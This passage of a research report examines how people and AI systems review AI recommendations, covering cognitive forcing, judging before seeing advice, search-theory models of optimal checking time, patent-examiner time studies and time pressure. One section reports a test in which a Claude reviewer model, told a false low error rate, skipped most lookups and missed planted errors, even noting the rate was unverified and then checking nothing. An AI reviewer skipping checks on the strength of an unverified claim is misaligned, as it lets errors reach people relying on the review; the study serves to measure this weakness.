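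More than 80% of the assisted participants in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and they put the error rate at about 20% (it was actually 17%). So the main problem here can't be that participants didn't know the AI could be wrong. A reviewer who knows how often a system fails still doesn't know which item to distrust, and the word "Verify" on Skitka's flight display didn't identify one either.

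### Cognitive forcing

Designers can instead change what happens when a reviewer makes a decision. Medicine has long used checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and the rule that a doctor must exclude an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied these "cognitive forcing functions" to AI advice. They argued that people rarely study each explanation and decide whether to follow the AI from a general impression of how good it is, so a better explanation doesn't help unless something makes them think about it.

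In one study, 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. The others were given one of three forcing designs, which delayed the suggestion. They had to click a button to see it, give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it, or wait 30 seconds while they were told that the AI was processing the image.

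| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, a moderate to large standardised effect of 0.66. People with no AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no measurable difference. Since the AI was right about three meals out of four, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those meals, from roughly 72% to 67%. These two figures are back-calculated from rounded averages, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

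The three forcing designs didn't produce clearly different results, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first over a button or a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, but on average participants only mildly disliked the forcing designs. They found these designs more complex, but the differences in preference and trust could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational, as participants who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gained more from the forcing designs. On the full task of naming both the ingredient and the best substitute, their accuracy with wrong suggestions rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else.

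Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the experiment's three forcing designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations.

### Whether the first judgment survives

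Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer helps only if the reviewer keeps that judgment when it is right. In the first of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the wrong assessment in the third case. In that case, 66% of participants who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

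Then the first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43%, against 34% for the other group at the same stage, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's view, so another 32 must have settled on "medium". A log would have recorded those 32 decisions as overrides, although they were still wrong. A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and less ambiguous statements, also found no clear difference between the groups. The AI gave wrong advice in three of the cases, and about 30% of each group judged all three correctly.

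Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found a similar loss when 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetes patients, first alone and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone (46%). When it was right, they corrected about the same share of their wrong answers, 200 of 481 (42%).

The best evidence for judging first is more recent. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios, each with four possible teaching plans and four possible rationales. Half of the AI recommendations each trainee received were misleading. For example, one scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work. The misleading recommendation was to call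 on students at random, on the grounds that her silence showed a lack of engagement.

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right rationale. If 40% of answers in the AI-first group had been right, that would mean about 56% in the judge-first group. When the advice was good, judging first seemed to lower the odds slightly, to 0.82 times those of the AI-first group, but this could be chance. If 80% of answers in the AI-first group had been right, the estimate for the judge-first group would be 77%, with a confidence interval of 71% to 82%.

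One possible reason the trainees kept their judgments and Agudo's participants didn't is that the trainees had recorded a rationale as well as a verdict, so they had an argument to set against the AI's. Agudo's participants had recorded only a rating, and then had a button to confirm the AI's rating. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

### Questions, reasons and delays

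If reviewers must give reasons, it matters whether they do so before or after seeing the AI's answer. In Yan's experiment, both groups of trainees had to choose a rationale. Those who saw the AI's recommendation first could take their rationale from it, and they reproduced a misleading plan together with its rationale more often than those who judged first. A reviewer who has just read "loyal customer, reasonable request" can likewise type those words into the reason box.

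An interface can also include questions for the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines" that do this, and Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea. After the stages described above, their participants saw the AI's answer a second time with one of six additions, such as a text explanation, confidence levels or questions written by an AI. Each addition was shown to 18 people. Confidence levels significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004), but the questions did not (p = 0.302), nor did asking participants to state their own confidence and estimate the AI's. The questions also scored lowest for ease and usefulness, at 3.9 compared with 5.4 for the text explanation. Chen and colleagues mostly report significance tests, so the size of the gains is hard to judge, and with such small groups the study could have missed a useful effect of the questions.

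Other additions can make people more sceptical without making them more discerning. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions alone and then saw advice from a language model. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or without a direct statement of the answer. All three versions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants generally got no better at telling when to rely on the advice.

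A forced delay adds a more predictable amount of time. Thirty seconds on each of 1,000 invoices adds more than eight hours of waiting, and a clerk with other work open will probably turn to that work during the delays. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a system that imposes a ten-second pause after showing its answer, but only when the user's trust in it is high. A button that reveals the AI's answer on request adds almost no time, though a busy reviewer can click it immediately in every case.

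### Too little weight on the AI

All these remedies assume that reviewers follow the AI too much, but experts sometimes follow it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing them helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help.

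Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist's reading alone would make the odds 3 to 1 in favour of disease, and the AI's prediction alone would make them 4 to 1. If the two rested on separate evidence, she should multiply them and get 12 to 1. But if the AI's prediction already reflects everything she saw, the right odds are still 4 to 1. If she then discounts the AI's odds to 2 to 1 but multiplies anyway, she gets 6 to 1, which is too confident even though she gave the AI too little weight.

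In the researchers' model, if radiologists only underweighted the AI's predictions, the predictions would still help them, though less than they could. Ignoring the overlap, however, can make radiologists worse off with the AI than without it. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

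General practitioners show the same pattern. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish doctors to assess descriptions of possible urinary infections before and after receiving a test result. Some learned that the result came from an AI, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick test. The doctors changed their minds 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick test, and about a third largely ignored the AI. When the doctors saw both the AI's result and a second signal that added nothing new, they, too, failed to allow for the overlap.

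These doctors all judged first, but that probably doesn't explain why they revised their answers so little, because the dipstick group also judged first and revised theirs much more. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found no evidence that the order of the assessments affected diagnostic quality.

When the AI is good, judging first can lose some of the benefit of using it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and a language model that scored at least 87% on them by itself. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for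 those who answered first, although that difference could be due to chance too.

Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI can also anchor on the reviewer's answer. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had been told to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that it often didn't. An organisation that wants two separate judgments has to keep the reviewer's answer from the AI as well.

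### When judging first is worth its cost

Judging first helps with wrong recommendations and may do some harm with correct ones, so its value depends on how common errors are. Write *g* for the gain in accuracy on wrong recommendations and *l* for the loss on correct ones. With error rate *q*, overall accuracy improves when

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *l*

For the three forcing designs together, the meal experiment gives a rough *g* of 19 percentage points and an *l* of 5, so forcing improves accuracy only if more than about 21% of recommendations are wrong. Among 1,000 invoices with a 5% error rate, reviewers would fix about 10 more wrong recommendations but wrongly override about 48 more correct ones. Forcing would still be worthwhile if missing an error did more than five times as much harm as overriding a correct recommendation, which is quite plausible when the error is a wrong payment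 and the override causes only a short delay. Reviewers who can recheck the evidence whenever their answer differs from the AI's should also override fewer correct recommendations than people estimating carbohydrates. If *l* is close to zero, as Yan's results allow, forcing improves accuracy at almost any error rate.

Time is often the bigger obstacle to judging first. In Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice system, checking a flagged invoice takes about 75 seconds less than processing it by hand. Judging the whole invoice first would use up that saving, or about 21 hours per 1,000 invoices. The extra time could be worthwhile for large payments or refusals that are hard to reverse. For the rest, a reviewer could first commit to an answer on only the part where mistakes are expensive, such as the refund amount or whether any rule blocks payment. This compromise seems sensible, but none of these experiments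 tested it.

A reviewer's own first judgment is most useful when she is reasonably good at the task alone and knows something the AI doesn't, as the radiologists did with the clinical history. If she follows the same outdated procedure as the AI, judging first just repeats the AI's work. If the AI is much better than she is, most of their disagreements will be her errors.

Participants in Agudo and colleagues' study were often right until they saw the AI's view, and a confirm button then gave them an easy way to abandon their own judgment. The researchers suggest letting the person decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to an external auditor or a committee. This takes extra people's time only when the two answers differ.

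## How checking time turns into caught errors

A reviewer with the evidence in front of her still has to decide how long to spend on each invoice. In ten seconds she will miss errors that a longer look would reveal, but if she spends an hour, the AI may not save enough time to be worth using.

Search theory can help work out how long a check needs to be. It began in the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues studied antisubmarine warfare for the US Navy (Richardson, *Search Theory*, 1986). Koopman later published the part on how to divide limited effort among the places where a target might be (*The Theory of Search*, 1957). In October 2026, Lijo applied the same mathematics to people checking AI drafts.

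### The search curve

Suppose an invoice contains one error, and a clerk who kept looking would take κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. If she checks for *V* minutes, her chance of finding it is

s(*V*) = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where e is the constant 2.718 and e^(−*V*/κ) is the chance that she still hasn't found the error. Over many invoices, s(*V*) is her catch rate.

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of the errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The second five minutes add 23 points and the third only 9, because the reviewer finds about 18% of the remaining errors each minute, and fewer remain each time.

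The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula from a model in which a searcher crosses an area at random, passing over some spots twice and others never. A clerk whose eyes wander over a page likewise wastes time on places she has already checked. If the error could be in any of 100 places and she glances at 100 places at random, she has only a 63% chance of looking at the right one.

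### When to stop

Let *c* be the cost of an escaped error and *R* the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds, both in minutes of work. Finding an error then saves *c* − *R* minutes. With an error rate of *q*, a reviewer who has already checked for *V* minutes can expect each further minute to save about

*q* × (*c* − *R*) × e^(−*V*/κ) / κ

minutes of later work. She should continue while this is more than one, because the minute itself costs one. Setting the expression equal to one gives the best checking time:

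*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold *q*† is the error rate at which even the first moment of checking is only just worth the time it takes. If *q* is at or below *q*†, the best checking time is zero.

Lijo's illustration uses κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 5% of invoices are wrong, each minute of checking initially saves 5.9 minutes of later work, and this falls to one minute saved per minute spent after about 8.9 minutes. A clerk who stops then has caught about 83% of the errors, and 0.85% of all invoices still contain one. Checking, repairs and escaped errors together take about 14 minutes per invoice, compared with 30 if nobody checks.

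*The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) did a similar calculation for factory inspectors, deriving the best working speed by weighing time spent against errors made. Using the formula requires deciding how many minutes of checking it is worth spending to avoid each error, which is easier for a duplicate payment than for a wrongly refused claim.

### Better AI and easier checks

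The table shows the best check at different error rates, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Wrong recommendations | Best checking time | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the clerk saves more than eleven minutes per item, but she misses just as many errors. She has less reason to keep looking, so she stops sooner, and the shorter check cancels out the AI's improvement. The number of missed errors falls only once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%. To be confident that the rate was that low, an organisation would need to audit several hundred items and find no errors.

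A manager who saw only the escaped errors might conclude that the new system was no better than the old one. The catch rate would have fallen from 96% to 58%, although the clerk behaved sensibly throughout.

Making the evidence easier to check can reduce both checking time and escaped errors. If a better screen cuts κ from 5 minutes to 2, the best checking time for invoices with a 5% error rate falls from 8.9 minutes to 5.4, and escaped errors fall from 8.5 per 1,000 invoices to 3.4. Lijo presents this as a formal version of Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

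At low error rates, however, making checks easier can increase the time a reviewer spends on them. If 1% of invoices are wrong, the same improvement raises the best checking time from 0.8 minutes to 2.2, because checks that weren't worth making before now are. In this example, small improvements in κ reduce checking time only when the error rate is above about 2.3%. They reduce the total cost, including escaped errors, whenever any checking is worthwhile.

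### The cost of trusting the AI too much

So far the reviewer has known the true error rate. Suppose instead that 5% of invoices are wrong but she believes the figure is 0.5%. Because 0.5% is below the threshold, she doesn't check, and all 50 errors in every 1,000 invoices escape. Her timesheet looks good because she saves about nine minutes per invoice on checking and repairs. But the extra escaped errors lose the company about 25 minutes per invoice, for a net loss of about 16 minutes.

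The opposite mistake does less harm. If she believed that half the invoices were wrong, she would check each one for 20 minutes and lose about 7 minutes per invoice compared with the best check.

Lijo also gives a general formula for the loss from overestimating the AI's reliability. If a reviewer believes the AI's error rate is 1/*m* of its true value but still checks a little, the total loss per item rises by κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes. For example, if the true error rate is 20% and she believes it is 2%, she checks for 4.3 minutes when she should check for 15.8. She misses ten times as many errors as she would at 15.8 minutes, and the total loss rises by 33.5 minutes per item.

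A reviewer can also check too little even when she knows the error rate. If a wrong payment takes ten hours of the company's time but only one hour of the clerk's, her own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. When 5% of invoices are wrong, she does best to skip the check, even though that is bad for the company.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict. In its model, a worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. A small difference in how well she checks can change which option she chooses. A more capable AI can make results worse if it leads a poor checker to stop doing the work herself. Overestimating the AI makes such losses more common, while paying workers for checking that the employer can observe makes them rarer.

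### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested how a wrong belief affects AI reviewers, not people. One of Anthropic's Claude models checked one-page briefs drafted by another. Each brief had nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings, and in some drafts Lijo planted one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups.

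Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking everything in a draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every brief and missed no errors. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per brief and none at all in 29 of the 40. It missed nine of the 12 errors, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of the finished briefs. Based on the times the instructions assigned to lookups and errors, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft but lost 135 minutes per draft to the errors it missed.

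A third version included the 3% rate but instructed the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer still missed errors in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

Across the three versions, the reviewer corrected the figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. In all 16 cases where an error went uncorrected, the reviewer had never looked at such a line.

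This is good evidence that a false error rate can disable a review step, but the result depends heavily on the instructions. The stated error rate was 3% and the break-even point for checking was 4.5%, so skipping the check was the correct choice given the model's instructions. People rarely have such exact figures, and they may not act on them so consistently. The study was small, used one reviewer model and relied on planted errors, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Lijo, an independent researcher who works on AI software, had substantial help from Claude in preparing the study.

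The reviewer didn't follow the formula for *V*\* closely either. When it knew the true error rate, it should have checked a little more each time the rate rose. Instead, it used either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews, and at 10% or above it checked everything in every review. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people doing an inspection task also often used simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan.

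### Checking in order

The search curve describes a reviewer who searches at random. A reviewer who works down a list and checks each item properly once does better, and her catch rate rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%. Koopman, whom the U.S. Coast Guard quotes, thought real searches fall between these extremes. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) likewise treats random search as a lower bound on inspectors' performance and systematic search as an upper bound.

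Suppose the list takes ten minutes, so finding an error still takes five minutes on average. Each minute adds ten percentage points to the catch rate, so the last minute is worth as much as the first. With the same costs as before, the clerk should complete the list if more than about 1.7% of invoices are wrong and skip it otherwise. At an error rate of 5%, she would spend ten minutes and catch every error, whereas the best random check takes 8.9 minutes and catches 83%.

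Checking everything or nothing can therefore make sense when a short list covers it all, as it did for the AI reviewer. Lijo estimates that a single lookup would have been slightly better than either, by less than a minute per draft at an error rate of 2% and about four minutes at 5%.

Working in order helps less if the reviewer often looks at an error without noticing it. The U.S. Coast Guard calculated how many targets imperfect searches find with the same effort that a perfect detector needs to find them all. Two passes that each notice half of the remaining targets find 75%. Four passes that each notice a quarter find 68%, close to the 63% for random search.

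### Likely places and multiple errors

A good reviewer often knows where to look first. According to Richardson, the best way to find a lost object is to start where it is most likely to be and search outwards as more time becomes available. The AI reviewer searched in a similar way. When Lijo allowed it one lookup, it caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught them all.

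This knowledge makes the first minutes of a check more productive and the later ones less productive. Suppose half the errors take an average of one minute to find and the other half take nine. The overall average is still five minutes, but at an error rate of 5% the best length for a check is now 5.2 minutes, which catches 72% of errors. Almost all the missed errors are hard ones. A clerk who judges her work by the errors she catches would see mostly easy ones and might think she misses very little.

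The exponential curve doesn't fit every search. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called it fairly realistic for many military uses but noted definite drawbacks in others. Lijo tried two other curves and found that the formula for *V*\* no longer held and that escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. But whatever the shape of the curve, a reviewer who over-trusts the AI by underestimating its error rate never checks for longer than one who knows the rate, and never lets fewer errors through.

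An organisation that wants to use these formulas has to estimate the curve from its own reviews, and a small sample can give a misleading estimate. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi illustrate the method with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases, from which they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The AI alone was right in 14 cases and the clinician using the AI was right in 15, so the estimate depends on a difference of one case.

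The model also assumes at most one error per item. If an invoice contains three errors, and the clerk has an 83% chance of finding each, she will almost certainly find at least one but has only a 57% chance of finding them all, so it seems sensible to treat the first error as a reason to keep looking. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* works out the best stopping time for orderly searches of items that may contain several defects.

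Another assumption is that the clerk spends the full *V* minutes even if she finds the error early. If she stops when she finds it, she approves an item once the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%. In Lijo's example, errors then escape in 0.60% of all items when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and in 0.84% when it is wrong 2% of the time. Slightly more errors escape with the better AI because she approves more items.

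### Errors that more time won't reveal

If the screen doesn't show the policy, a clerk can check the $45,000 invoice for hours without learning that procurement had to review it. The simple curve doesn't account for this, because it eventually reaches 100%, which implies that enough time would reveal any error.

*Two-component model of security inspection*, by Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, describes a curve that levels off sooner. They analysed how 416 airport screeners judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. They attribute the rising part of the curve to the time needed to search the image, and the plateau to how much the screener can learn from it. The model fitted the screeners' results well. Screeners who had completed a computer training programme found bombs in 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others, and were also better at telling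 bombs from harmless objects. Knowledge can therefore raise the plateau as well as speed up the search.

To add a plateau to the review model, let *p* be the share of errors that the reviewer could find with unlimited time. The catch rate becomes

s(*V*) = *p* × (1 − e^(−*V*/κ))

and the best checking time becomes κ ln(*pq*/*q*†), or zero if *pq* is below the threshold. With a 5% error rate and the same costs as before, the results are:

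| Errors that the evidence can reveal (*p*) | Best checking time | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 8.3 minutes | 73% | 13.5 |
| 60% | 6.3 minutes | 43% | 28.5 |

If the evidence can reveal only 60% of errors, the reviewer should check for less time, even though more errors escape. Doubling her time from 6.3 minutes to 12.6 would raise the catch rate only from 43% to 55%.

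A more accurate AI also becomes more valuable, because the reviewer can't catch its hidden errors. Halving the error rate to 2.5% would reduce escaped errors from 28.5 to 18.5 per 1,000, whereas in the model without a plateau it would have left them unchanged. Better evidence would reduce them more. With the error rate still at 5%, raising *p* from 60% to 90% would reduce escaped errors to 13.5 per 1,000 and justify two more minutes of checking.

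Both *p* and the best checking time are zero for errors like the one in the $45,000 invoice as long as the policy stays off the screen. The company would do better to display the policy or have the software hold every invoice above $25,000 until procurement reviews it.

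## What happened when reviewers had more or less time

If the search curve is roughly right, reviewers who lose time should miss more errors. Testing this requires changing the review time while keeping the items the same, which employers rarely do on purpose. The US Patent and Trademark Office has done it for decades as a side effect of promoting examiners, since each promotion reduces their hours per application.

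Patent examiners review applications from human inventors, but their job resembles reviewing AI recommendations in that approval is the default. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless she can find and explain a reason to reject it, even if she runs out of time.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, which includes reading it, searching earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writing a decision and answering the applicant's arguments. Each promotion cuts the time allowed per application by 10% to 15%, so an examiner at the top grade studied gets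 about half the time allowed at grade 7.

The researchers compared each examiner with herself at earlier grades, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners don't affect the result. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field roughly at random, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better ones. In this report's terms, the error rate stays about the same while review time changes.

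| Pay grade | Hours per application (artificial intelligence) | Change in grant rate since grade 7 (all fields) | Same, separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
| 11 | 35.1 | +6.4 points | +1.6 points |
| 12 | 31.6 | +10.2 points | +3.2 points |
| 13 | 27.5 | +13.5 points | +5.0 points |
| 13, with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | +16.1 points | +7.7 points |
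| 14 | 23.4 | +19.0 points | +10.8 points |

Across all grades, examiners granted 68% of applications, so even the smaller estimate is a large change. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as many hours as a grade 7 examiner, the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

Examiners also searched less. On average, examiners rather than applicants had found 55% of the prior art in granted patents, and this share was 4 percentage points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7. Rejections for obviousness, which can require an examiner to piece together several earlier documents, became a smaller share of all rejections. Rejections because an invention isn't useful or isn't legally patentable subject matter need no search, and these didn't fall.

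Promotion can also change how closely examiners are supervised. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off some or all of their own work, and supervisors may relax informally before that. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. They jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again while the examiner stayed in the grade. At grade 14 the rate was about 7 points lower after nine years than at the start. Supervision doesn't easily explain this pattern, because supervisors would have to relax suddenly and then slowly tighten up again. Examiners who lose time at promotion and gradually learn to manage with less would produce it.

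Hurried examiners might approve more applications because they miss more faults or because they drop their weaker objections. Frakes and Wasserman therefore checked whether owners later paid to keep their patents in force. Owners were 22 points less likely to renew patents from grade 14 than those from grade 7 after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. The researchers infer that the extra patents were of below-average quality.

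That inference is reasonable, but the eight-year figure is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. They made up at most about a quarter of the patents granted at grade 14, so even if none had been renewed, the average would have fallen by only about 26 points. Renewal also depends on whether a patent makes money, which is separate from whether the examiner should have granted it.

### A second opinion from Europe

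Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, used a better check on the quality of drug patents. Drug companies usually seek the same protection from the European Patent Office, which has similar rules but spends more time on each application and uses teams of examiners. If the American examiner granted a patent and the European office rejected the matching application, the American decision is more likely to have been a mistake.

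The study distinguishes patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents, which cover features such as the dose or whether the drug is a capsule or a cream. Frakes and Wasserman compared patents granted in the year before and the year after a promotion. After a promotion, the share of secondary patents that Europe also allowed fell by 9.7 points, plus or minus about 4 points. The average over the two years was 86%. For active-ingredient patents, the share fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance, although the sample had only 162 of these patents, compared with 948 secondary ones.

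The difference makes sense if examiners can check active ingredients faster, since a slightly earlier deadline matters little to a reviewer who can finish well within her time. Examiners can search for a chemical structure with good tools and apply fairly clear rules about what counts as new. For a slow-release version of a known drug, they have to search a much wider range of documents and then judge whether the idea was obvious.

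The decline in quality didn't last. European allowance stayed low for several quarters after a promotion and returned to about its earlier level by the end of the year. Examiners may have adapted to the shorter review time, or they may have relaxed for a while after being promoted, a possibility Frakes and Wasserman raise.

A 2010 reform helps to separate these explanations because it gave every examiner two more hours per application, regardless of promotion. The European office then allowed secondary patents more often, and active-ingredient patents as often as before. The promotion effect also seemed weaker when the European office had acted first. The American examiner might then have had its search report to work from, and this better evidence apparently made up for some of the lost time.

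Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time on secondary drug patents would save more in later litigation than it would cost the patent office.

### AI advice under time pressure

A hurried reviewer can easily save time by accepting the AI's recommendation. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to treatments. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

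In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one recommending 60 seconds per puzzle, though they could take longer. Some people saw the AI's answer immediately, some answered before seeing it and could then revise, some had no AI, and some saw a mixture. Choosing a second-best medicine earned half a mark.

| | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer | Followed the AI when it wasn't best | Average score |
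|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% |
| No AI | 86 → 44 | – | 66% → 51% |

Time pressure made people follow the AI's poor advice much more often when they saw its answer before giving their own. Among people who answered first, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance. Scores barely fell in either group, but they fell by 15 points among people without AI. The AI was right often enough to make up for most of the damage from rushing. A manager looking at average accuracy would see little wrong, even though people were accepting many more of the AI's errors.

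In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, time pressure didn't clearly increase reliance on poor AI advice. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who saw the AI's answer first followed its poor advice 56% of the time with a timer and 51% without. One reason may be that people kept up their pace after the timer disappeared. Office staff might also keep rushing in the quieter weeks after a busy month-end, but the experiment can't establish that because it tested people on only a few minutes of puzzles.

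The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the task is shortened. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. Time pressure may favour whichever answer came first, whether it is the AI's or the reviewer's own.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task from their own work. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

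The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, where the expert ignores the AI, to 1, where she adopts its figure. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it, a small increase but unlikely to be due to chance. If a pathologist's own estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, her final estimate would be 49.8% at a reliance of 0.49 and 51% at 0.55.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same experiment to see whether this extra reliance led to mistakes. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. Experts who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI, in 19 of 280 estimates made with the timer and 19 of 280 made without it.

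These mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 without it. That difference could be due to chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much. Some of the changes may not have come from the AI, because experts' estimates of tumour cells vary anyway and nobody repeated the task without the AI.

Across all the images, experts using the AI were off by 11.7 points without the timer and 12.2 with it. Working alone, they were off by 13.6 and 15.3. As with the alien puzzles, the AI seems to have helped keep average accuracy up when time was short. There is no sign in the pathology data that the timer made experts abandon correct judgments more often, though with 28 people and 20 images, a modest effect could easily go undetected.

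### Longer deliberation without better decisions

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that reviewers slowed down when the decision was important but followed more of the AI's wrong advice. Fifty-two online participants looked at "X-rays" of virtual creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a disease, defined as at least two symptoms from a list. They judged 40 images alone and then again with an AI that was wrong on 12.

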